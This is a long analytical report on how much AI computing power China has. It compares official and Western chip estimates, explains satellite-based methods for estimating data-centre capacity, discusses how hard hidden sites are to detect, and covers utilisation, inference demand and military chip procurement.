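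The two figures also cover different machines. The TOP500 includes at most 500 systems worldwide, and only if someone runs a standard test on them and submits the result. MIIT adds up AI chips in data centres across China, most of which nobody would enter in a supercomputer ranking.

The same comparison would make American computing look just as hidden. According to Tao, Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so the American share would be about 14 million, or nearly 14,000 EFLOPS. That is over 3,000 times the combined speed of the three fastest American supercomputers on the TOP500. Most of those chips belong to well-known companies like Microsoft and Google, so nobody takes the gap as evidence of a secret American reserve.

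The official 1,882 EFLOPS equals 1.9 million H100s, and ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, published in the same month, was 1.8 million. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* is therefore wrong to argue that the gap between official and Western figures is too large for differences in method to explain, and that Western estimates from chip exports and satellite images have missed most of China's computing. A vice-minister had also announced a figure that included the supposedly hidden capacity at a press conference.

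### China's supercomputers and the TOP500

The true part of the claim is that China kept its best supercomputers off the TOP500 for years. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines as political tensions and US export controls increased. Chinese institutions had been keen to take part before then. In November 2025, China's fastest listed machine was below 0.1 EFLOPS, while America's El Capitan reached about 1.8 EFLOPS.

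This changed in June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place. It reached 2.198 EFLOPS, about 21% more than El Capitan. It was the first Chinese system to lead the ranking since 2017, according to Ma's *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (2026). LineShine kept first place in November, when China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

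LineShine alone is about seven times as fast as all the Chinese machines combined on the list that the "dark compute" article used. Repeating the article's calculation today with MIIT's latest total would reduce the ratio from 6,000 to less than 1,200, mostly because one supercomputer centre decided to submit a result.

Dongarra was probably right that China had better machines than the list showed, but hidden supercomputers wouldn't add much to its AI capacity. LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, uses ordinary processors and has no separate AI chips. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives its theoretical peak as 2.736 EFLOPS in the TOP500's number format. If it ran 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast, which would be typical for such processors, it would have about 11 EFLOPS, or 0.4% of China's intelligent computing. Ten secret copies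 of it would add only about 4%.

### What every count could miss

A chip is completely unknown only if analysts have missed its production or import and it is also missing from the reports that data centres send to officials. A military data centre might well be absent from MIIT's figures, but if its chips came from Huawei, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output would probably still include them.

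Smuggling could account for the most unknown chips. The top of Epoch AI's range is 940,000 H100-equivalents above its median. China could also be making chips that go unreported. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the shortage of high-bandwidth memory makes a large secret supply of finished chips much less likely. China could still make more chips like the 950PR, which uses slower memory, but those are less useful for training.

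Electricity use doesn't narrow estimates of China's AI computing much. According to People's Daily, China's data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 19 GW. The AI chips in the official total would need roughly 2.5 to 7 GW at full power. The official total is therefore plausible, but this calculation is too uncertain to rule out a million extra H100s.

A reasonable guess is that the official total omits a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025 would rise to about 2 million, 400,000 more than the official figure. The gap would exceed a million only if smuggling were close to the top of Epoch AI's range and owners had left most of the smuggled chips out of their reports.

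Much larger reserves are very hard to believe. Ten times China's official capacity would be 26 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had in early 2026 by the estimate ChinaTalk cites. World totals also contain errors. In April, Epoch AI cut its own by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, after finding a mistake in how it had handled Oracle's chips (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). That correction was larger than ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-made AI chips.

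National totals are therefore good evidence against a vast secret reserve, but they can't reveal a single secret cluster. Even 100,000 H100s would be less than 4% of China's official capacity, and nobody can count the country's chips that precisely.

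## What can outsiders learn without China's cooperation?

Foreign analysts can probably find most of China's very large AI data centres without its help, and they can estimate each one's electrical power fairly well. Their estimates of computing power are much rougher, and they can rarely tell what a site is computing or for whom.

The best-documented example is a Huawei campus in Horinger, the cluster near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public records that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation.

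### Counting cooling units

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the servers' power from this equipment. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. They then estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Finally, they add up the capacities and allow for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate the site's IT power, meaning the electricity available to servers and network equipment.

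The model works well where analysts have been able to check it. At a Google data centre in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW. At sites with less direct evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI used some of this evidence to tune the model, so the model may do worse at a new site. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

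Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

The Horinger campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has so little cooling. In an image from August 2026, one northern building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. Neither building had changed for at least six months, so the builders didn't seem to be still adding cooling. In the same space, modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power as the industry average, so these buildings probably hold ordinary servers, if any.

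That left two buildings in the West zone and two in the South that looked complete and had dense cooling. The model estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW.

### Telling whether a building is running

A finished building may still be empty, so the analysts looked for signs of activity. In one image, water vapour seems to hang above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts". A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour.

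Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's history building by building. The first was running by June 2025. Another had most of its cooling towers by March 2026, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI didn't count it as running. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August.

The fourth building showed no sign of operation. In September 2026 a local government announced that the building's completion filing had gone through. Epoch AI allows another three months for installing servers, so it expects the building to start up in December.

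Weather sometimes helps outsiders tell which chillers are running. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site north-west of Beijing where snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers in December 2025. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it.

### From power to chips

The 286 MW figure is what the cooling could support if all four buildings were full. Epoch AI multiplies it by about 76%, the reported share of rack space in use across the Horinger New Area. That gives 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three in operation. The rest of the calculation goes like this:

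1. Huawei owns the chips, so they are probably its own Ascend models.
2. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales show which models the company was selling at each date. Cottier and Bye assume that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. This gives a mix of 910Bs and 910Cs for the first building and only 910Cs for the others.
3. The 170 MW then supports about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network.
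4. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, so the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the occupancy figure, which covers a whole district rather than just Huawei's buildings. At 40% occupancy, close to the rates in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, the three Horinger buildings would hold about 43,000 H100-equivalents. But Huawei's occupancy could also be higher than the district's, because the company has good reason to fill its own flagship campus.

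The type of chip matters even more at some sites. On 6 November 2026, according to its revision log, *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu in Anhui province, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed that all the chips were 910Cs, and now it assumes a mix that includes 83,600 of Nvidia's much slower H20s. On the same day it cut its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

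Cottier and Bye point out that Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, which they consider plausible. This check has limited value because the same sales estimates went into the calculation. Hohhot's total for AI computing, equal to about 121,000 H100s, is a more independent check. Huawei's campus would make up two-thirds of that total, which is possible but leaves little for the city's other data centres, so Epoch AI's estimate may be a bit high. The city's figure may also predate the building that started up in August, which added about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

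### The largest known sites

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower that figure to 5.5%.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for five Chinese sites, with Colossus 2 for comparison. The last column divides power by computing.

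| Site | Assumed chips | IT power in operation | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Inner Mongolia | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Mostly Huawei 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Huawei Wuhu, Anhui | Nvidia H20 and several Huawei models | 197 MW | 53,000 | 3.7 |
| Envision Galaxy, Inner Mongolia | – | 118 MW | 48,000 | 2.5 |
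| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 5.3 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.8 |

According to Cottier and Bye, only the VNET and Wuhu sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This differs somewhat from the table, in which VNET's site has about 50% more computing than Horinger, while Wuhu has more power but, since the November revision, less computing.

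VNET's lead depends on which chips it uses. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* assumes they are 910Cs and says ByteDance may own them. If the buildings were full of H20s, as Epoch AI assumes for Alibaba's site, 221 MW would support only about 42,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the campus to grow to 700 MW by late 2027.

China's less efficient chips make its large computing sites easier to see from above. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 MW with Horinger's mix of chips, but only about 85 MW with Colossus 2's. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia Blackwells could therefore fit the same computing power into a much smaller building.

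### How complete is the search?

Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs broadly and studied several of the top contenders in depth. That is a good way to find the biggest sites that people talk about, but it doesn't count every site. The five Chinese sites in the table have a total of about 337,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of China's official total. They are only five of the fifty or so Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips.

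Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media, then studies them in satellite images. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the sites are American, so its coverage of China is probably lower.

A search of the hubs would also miss sites elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises a Bloomberg investigation into planned data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, which have no hubs. Together, their chips would have more computing power than Horinger. The plans depended on the companies getting the chips despite American export controls.

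A data centre belonging to Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM models, is a harder test of the search. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site using only Chinese chips and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. With chips as efficient as Horinger's, a full site of that size would have roughly 340,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. No Chinese site in the table is nearly that large. Perhaps only a small part of the site is running, or Epoch AI lists it under another name. Otherwise, the search missed what may be the largest AI site in China. It's hard to say which explanation is right, because Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and the location isn't public.

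Analysts also don't publish everything they find. In an older database of over 500 computing clusters, Epoch AI removed the names of the Chinese ones, rounded their figures and kept the details private to protect its sources.

### Permits, tenders and power lines

Written records can provide details that satellite images leave out. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the generators' number and power. Chinese records are patchier because what gets published varies by local government.

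If officials publish the result of a project's energy review, it can be a better guide to a planned site's electricity use than an image of its construction. Environmental approvals can also help if they describe generators or cooling. But both documents describe plans, and companies often build less, or later, than they proposed.

Tenders and contracts are among the few public records that can identify a customer. The two Shanghai districts that rent cloud services from China Mobile published the buyer, the seller and the price. But cloud contracts don't usually specify which building the machines are in, and a company that rents from another company doesn't have to hold a public tender.

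Company filings, such as the bank filing that gave the serial number of a rack of Blackwell chips in Shanghai, sometimes reveal more than the filers probably intended. Companies also describe their sites to attract business. VNET has said that its Ulanqab campus is meant for large language models and handles requests related to training, which satellite images could not show.

Local reporters can go and look. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* cites a report by the financial news outlet Yicai that more than thirty data centres are visible on a drive through one industrial zone in Ulanqab. It names Alibaba, Apple, Huawei and ByteDance among the companies the city has attracted. Chang and Li report in *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* that Huawei and all three state carriers run the Wuhu computing hub together, so an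 analyst who finds a building there still has to work out which of the four uses it.

Power infrastructure is harder to hide. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* maps the inland clusters using substations, new power plants and planning information. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, but the cables coming out are still visible. A substation's size gives a rough upper limit on the power a site can draw, though this limit is less informative if the substation also supplies a nearby factory.

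Satellite images also help check companies' public claims. In August 2026 Envision (2026), a green-technology company, announced the opening of its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which it said has the world's largest single AI data centre building and a design capacity of over 2 GW. Epoch AI counts 118 MW in operation, and only from November. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found similar mismatches between announcements and images at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee.

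Outsiders can inspect data centres cheaply using commercial satellite images, which cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A resolution of 50 centimetres is enough to show a data centre's main features, but analysts need better than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

Most of these records exist because companies want customers and cities want investment, so a site that its owner wants to hide would probably leave far fewer of them.

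### Restricted access to Chinese records

China has made some of its public records harder to reach from abroad. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that Qichacha, a database of Chinese companies, began asking users for a Chinese phone number that April. US government agencies and think tanks had relied on Qichacha for years, and the change meant outsiders could no longer easily check many of their findings. Overseas users also reported losing access to Wind, a large financial data provider, and couldn't download some Chinese master's theses.

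Government websites are a bigger problem for anyone looking for permits. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries, and more than half were inaccessible. Only about 10% explicitly blocked foreign visitors in general, so many of the other failures may have more ordinary causes, such as badly maintained servers. Brussee argues that local officials do most of the blocking on their own initiative, in response to pressure from above over cybersecurity. Their worries include foreigners collecting data in bulk and doing open-source intelligence.

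National policy documents are easier to get. *Mitigating missingness in analysing Chinese policy* notes that the State Council's policy database is mostly available and that the legal database PKULaw is still open to subscribers, although its operators try hard to prevent bulk downloads. The restrictions therefore affect national plans less than local records, which are the ones that show what is in a particular building.

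These barriers probably matter most to independent analysts, because an intelligence service can easily get a Chinese phone number or an internet connection inside China. The barriers are also incomplete, since Epoch AI could still use a local government's notice about Horinger in September 2026.

### How small a site can analysts find?

*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asks which methods would find an undeclared AI data centre and at what size they stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start with sites that nobody is trying to hide:

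| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Mostly yes |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | No |

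The 10 MW threshold comes from one test of an image classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this test doesn't establish the smallest size analysts could detect with more effort.

There are also exceptions above the threshold. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Water-cooled chillers are also usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the cooling towers they need are usually outdoors.

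Chinese sites probably reach the threshold with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents use 10 MW, which is about right for Nvidia's H100. The same computing would take 21 MW at Horinger's efficiency and 53 MW with H20s. A cluster of 10,000 Huawei 910Cs, about the size that CAICT recommends for training a large general-purpose model, would need about 15 MW. Even the smallest sites suited to such training should therefore be visible from orbit, though only barely.

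However, an analyst who can see a 15 MW data centre in Ulanqab or Horinger may not be able to identify it as an AI site, because it has many neighbours that look much the same. The analyst would need some reason to think that this one was full of AI chips.

The paper's other methods depend on access. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from better angles, but China can refuse them its airspace. They too can photograph only the outside. Electricity records could reveal a data centre by its high, steady consumption, although some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. Foreign observers would need the grid company's cooperation to get those records. Informants and leaked documents could reveal a site of any size, but small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

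### Deliberately hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten do not trust the 10,000 threshold when the owner actively hides a site. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

That seems right for China. A hidden site with Huawei chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need more power than all of Horinger now uses. A government might put it inside a large factory that already has heavy cooling and its own substation, but it would still have to supply the electricity, bring in well over 100,000 chips and keep the builders from talking. A site a tenth of that size would be much easier to hide.

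Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip production to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million. The limit would then be the roughly one million chips still unaccounted for worldwide.

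This limit is too high to constrain much. A million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in one place would need over 2 GW, far more than Colossus 2, and would be the most conspicuous data centre in the world. The visibility of large sites sets a much lower limit than the number of missing chips does. Missing chips matter more if their owner spreads them over dozens of small sites, but using them for one large model would then require training across sites.

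### What is running, and for whom

All the physical methods measure a building and its power, so outsiders can learn little from them about the work inside. Vapour above a cooling tower shows that servers are producing heat, but those servers could be training a new model, answering questions for an online shop or running simulations for a university.

A training run can also fall between satellite images. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, and its history of the site has no observation between June 2025 and March 2026. That gap is long enough for eight consecutive runs as long as the 33-day run on nine clusters. Governments with their own satellites can look much more often, but they would still see only the roof, not what the computers inside are running.

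Outsiders often have to guess who is using a data centre. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at the VNET site from VNET to ByteDance, and marked the new entry as speculative. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental deals are often secret. This is equally true of American and Chinese sites. At a site like VNET's, a second customer could rent a few thousand chips for two months without causing any change visible in satellite images.

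Intelligence services can also recruit an engineer, intercept messages or break into a company's network, which could reveal both the job and the customer. How well these methods work in China's data centres isn't public.

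## What is the capacity used for?

Running finished models probably uses more of China's working AI computing capacity than training new ones does. Some large customers are publicly known, but little public evidence links particular models to particular sites. Military units and universities appear in public procurement records, often as buyers of small numbers of chips. No public source documents a large training run concealed in the national computing network.

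### From glut to shortage

In 2024 and 2025, most news coverage of Chinese data centres was about how empty they were. Local governments had built them expecting state agencies and state companies to become customers, but many didn't. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters review of procurement documents, which found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Over 100 projects fell through in the eighteen months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The planning agency responded by checking new projects more strictly. According to one of Reuters' sources, it wanted builders to have a purchase agreement with a customer before starting.

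Reports of how much computing capacity was idle varied widely. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeated a Chinese media claim that up to 80% of new capacity was unused. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited a usage rate under 5%, but for ordinary processors in privately held servers, not AI chips. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick, describes an AI computing centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city that cost over 30 million yuan a year to run and was mostly empty.

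| Date | Who gave the figure | What it measures | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | State Information Centre, in The Star | Ordinary processors in privately held servers | Under 5% |
| Around 2024 | A state newspaper, cited by Irene and Nick | Rack space at one western centre | Under 50% |
| Around 2024 | The same newspaper | Installed servers at that centre | Under 30% |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed sources, in Malay Mail | Computing centres in general | 20 to 30% |
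| June 2026 | Xia Lixue, head of the software company Infinigence | AI computing centres nationwide | Under 60% |
| June 2026 | Fang Lei of DataCanvas | GPUs that a typical customer uses for one application | Rarely over 20% |

The last two figures come from interviews in the China Securities Journal. Both interviewees sell ways to use computing more efficiently, so they have a reason to emphasise waste. None of the figures seems to come from the live monitoring that officials now have.

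By 2026 the complaints were about shortage. At a Shanghai conference in November, an executive in Tencent's cloud business said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Tencent sells computing power, so prices are better evidence than its executive's opinion. The investor news site 中财网 reported that the monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, an increase of almost half. But China can't freely import H100s, so their price doesn't show that every kind of AI chip is scarce.

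Internet data services also used more electricity, consuming more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours in the part of 2026 covered by a mid-September CCTV News report, over 40% more than in the same period of 2025. Chinese data centres are clearly doing more work, but it is harder to tell whether each chip is busier, because companies also installed many new ones.

### How both can be true

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told the November conference that there are three rates to measure: the share of chips installed in racks, the share of those that customers have rented, and the share steadily doing useful work. A data centre can do well on one and badly on another. At the western centre that Irene and Nick describe, less than half the racks were full and the installed servers were less than 30% busy. The centre was therefore doing under 15% of the work it could have done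 with full racks and fully busy servers.

Fang compares his typical customer to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. The data centre's owner would count that customer's chips as fully rented.

The type of chip also matters, because general-purpose machines can't make up for a shortage of AI chips. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that companies were short of advanced computing while part of the country's slower capacity sat unused, because software was incompatible and buyers and sellers were poorly matched. Irene and Nick cite a trade newspaper's March 2026 finding that some western hubs still had mostly general-purpose computing.

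Some of the vacancy goes back to how the industry grew. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that Chinese companies first built for many small tenants, which left a lot of empty space when AI companies began to want large blocks. The report is from SemiAnalysis, which tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. Companies also need chips to use that space, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* names chip shortages as a limit on AI investment. It still expects such spending to double in 2026 as Chinese chip production rises and Nvidia's H200 becomes easier to get.

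So a shortage of fast chips in large clusters can exist alongside half-empty buildings in the west.

### Inference

Chinese users and programs increased their use of finished models from about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to about 500 trillion in June 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *从1000亿到500万亿*. Use more than tripled in the last three months of that period, from 140 trillion in March 2026. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* links the demand to AI agents, which search, read and call other software many times to finish one task. That could explain much of the increase, but officials may also have started counting more services. In December, 中财网 still gave a figure of 175 trillion, without explaining what it covered.

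MIIT's capacity totals don't separate inference from training, but the number of tokens processed allows a rough comparison. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the average model uses 20 billion active parameters, processing one day's 500 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^25 operations, about twice as many as it took to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

The true number is probably lower, because agents repeatedly send the same text to a model and servers can reuse stored results. If only a tenth of the tokens needed the full calculation, inference would still use as many operations every five days as LongCat-2.0's training did in around 33 days. Chinese companies would need six or seven training runs of that size under way at all times to use as many operations as inference. Chips also tend to work less efficiently on inference than on training, so inference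 takes up a larger share of chips than of operations.

Developers use a lot of computing for experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning, which published figures rarely include. ChinaTalk estimated from demand that training made up 23% of the computing China needed, but the estimate relied on weak assumptions. Inference probably uses more than half of the AI computing in use, and the evidence is consistent with a training share anywhere from a tenth to almost half.

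### Which models were trained in the hubs?

The published examples are few and mostly modest. The Shenzhen laboratory that found machines through the city's platform trained its model in Guizhou. 廉 reports that the company 草易达 used computing in Horinger to build a model that helps buyers and sellers of animal fodder agree on prices.

Published sources usually don't say where the largest models were trained. Meituan hasn't named the site where it trained LongCat-2.0, and Li and colleagues don't give the locations of their nine clusters. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, has a cluster of more than 10,000 chips in Hohhot, according to 廉. That is enough to train a large model, but 廉 doesn't connect the cluster to any of ByteDance's models.

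### Four places

**Qingyang** had no large server halls when the government chose it as a cluster in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had over 110 EFLOPS, and local officials expect more than 200 by the end of 2026, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). The newspaper reports that China Mobile's racks there are running at full capacity. The Beijing association found that well under half the rack space in Qingyang and two other clusters was in use. Both can be true, because the association's figure covers whole clusters rather than a single company's halls.

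CCTV News reported in October that a new data centre in Qingyang with more than 12,000 standard racks will train and run large models, including models for self-driving cars. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, it would have about 30 MW. If all of that went to AI servers as efficient as Huawei's in Horinger, the site would have about 14,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a large training run. CCTV also reported that updating a driving model would take hours instead of months, which sounds more like adjusting an existing model than training a new one. CCTV didn't name the customer.

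**Hohhot** has the best-documented users. Besides Volcano Engine, 廉 lists clusters from Parallel Technology and the chipmakers Huawei and Enflame. But Enflame sells chips and the other three sell computing to others, so the list doesn't show who the final users are. More is known about local users. In the city, 91 organisations run DeepSeek's models, and one hospital uses an AI assistant for doctors in small clinics. Hohhot aims to have over 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, more than three times what it had in the spring.

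**Zhongwei** has received many more orders in 2026, and CCTV News reports that builders are working through the winter to keep up. A new 500 MW solar farm supplies data centres there directly. People's Daily expects it to generate 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 110 MW. Neither report names a customer or gives a figure for AI work. Some of the orders may be for rack space, which was still the main business in 2025.

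**The Xinjiang-to-Chongqing link** is still partly a plan. Chongqing's government wants companies to build clusters of over 10,000 chips at a base in Xinjiang and connect them to Chongqing by two separate fibre routes. It calls the clusters "token factories", which suggests inference, though the plan also mentions training. Chongqing says 2,000 companies used computing under the programme in 2025, when it could schedule 30 EFLOPS. That averages about 15 H100-equivalents per company, even if all of it was in use. The plan doesn't name any of the companies.

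ByteDance is probably the largest customer nationwide. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of China's finished data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that share. Smaller AI developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax are major users of the large cloud companies' computing, according to Rhodium Group.

### Science, government and industry

There are many other uses, but the documented ones are small. The newspaper that published 廉's report also describes a centre in Meishan, Sichuan, with 0.232 EFLOPS of AI computing. The centre uses AI models and satellite images to check over 5 million hectares of farmland in about ten minutes. Another centre, in Taizhou, has 0.4 EFLOPS of Chinese-made Cambricon chips and has adapted models for 60 private companies. If these figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, the two centres have the computing power of about 235 and 400 H100s, respectively.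 Neither could train a leading general-purpose model in a reasonable time.

A company has put a satellite ground station beside the Lichuan AI computing centre in Hubei so that it can process images on site, Xinhua reports. The centre also serves local government and tourism. Hospitals use AI to read scans, and oil companies in Karamay, in Xinjiang, use it to analyse data from their wells. An undersea data centre off Shanghai handles inference and scientific computing for telecom carriers and leading AI companies, according to CCTV News.

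Scientific computing is hard to measure separately from AI because researchers increasingly combine the two. 李 reports that Qian Depei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, told a November conference that supercomputers now support AI training and inference, and that AI is changing how scientists run simulations. A job from a university could be a simulation, AI work, or both.

### Military and security use

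The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its tenders, which provide most of the direct evidence. WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific AI chip, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

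The buyers included units that work on nuclear simulations, war games and cyberattacks. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with Nvidia A100s to crack passwords, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces the trade through 374 companies and other organisations. The records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips but not that the chips arrived, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. Costello therefore went too far when he told reporters that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

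Other records describe what the military wants AI for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 for technology related to command, surveillance and targeting. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) collects more such documents from the military and the police. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau collected, but found in its own search that military-linked organisations were seeking and using Huawei chips.

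These records are much better evidence of inference than of large training runs. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and one or two servers are enough to run the largest of them. A military unit could keep those servers in its own building and never use the national network.

Universities with military ties have sought Nvidia's H200 chips since at least June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs*. They sometimes asked to rent computing instead of buying hardware, and renting is more relevant to the network. In many cases they wanted relatively few chips.

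The largest published example by far is the nine-cluster training run that the military's National University of Defense Technology led with a civilian laboratory. The run shows that a military institution can access about 10,000 chips, but not that the model had a military purpose. It is unclear whether access to any of the clusters came through the network's platforms.

Many other cases involve only a tie between organisations. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a Peking University purchase of networking equipment and servers whose stated use is medical AI, and notes that the university has indirect ties to the defence industry. It also lists a contract for four A100s for CAICT, the state think tank, to use in a communications management platform. Four A100s have slightly more computing power than one H100.

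Military contracts are also so common that having one is weak evidence of how a company uses its data centres. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, found that 1,560 organisations won at least one of 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 1,222 won only one. As with the 88 organisations in the Strider and SCSP study, a company with a contract may use its data centres only for civilian customers.

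### The public record on concealed runs

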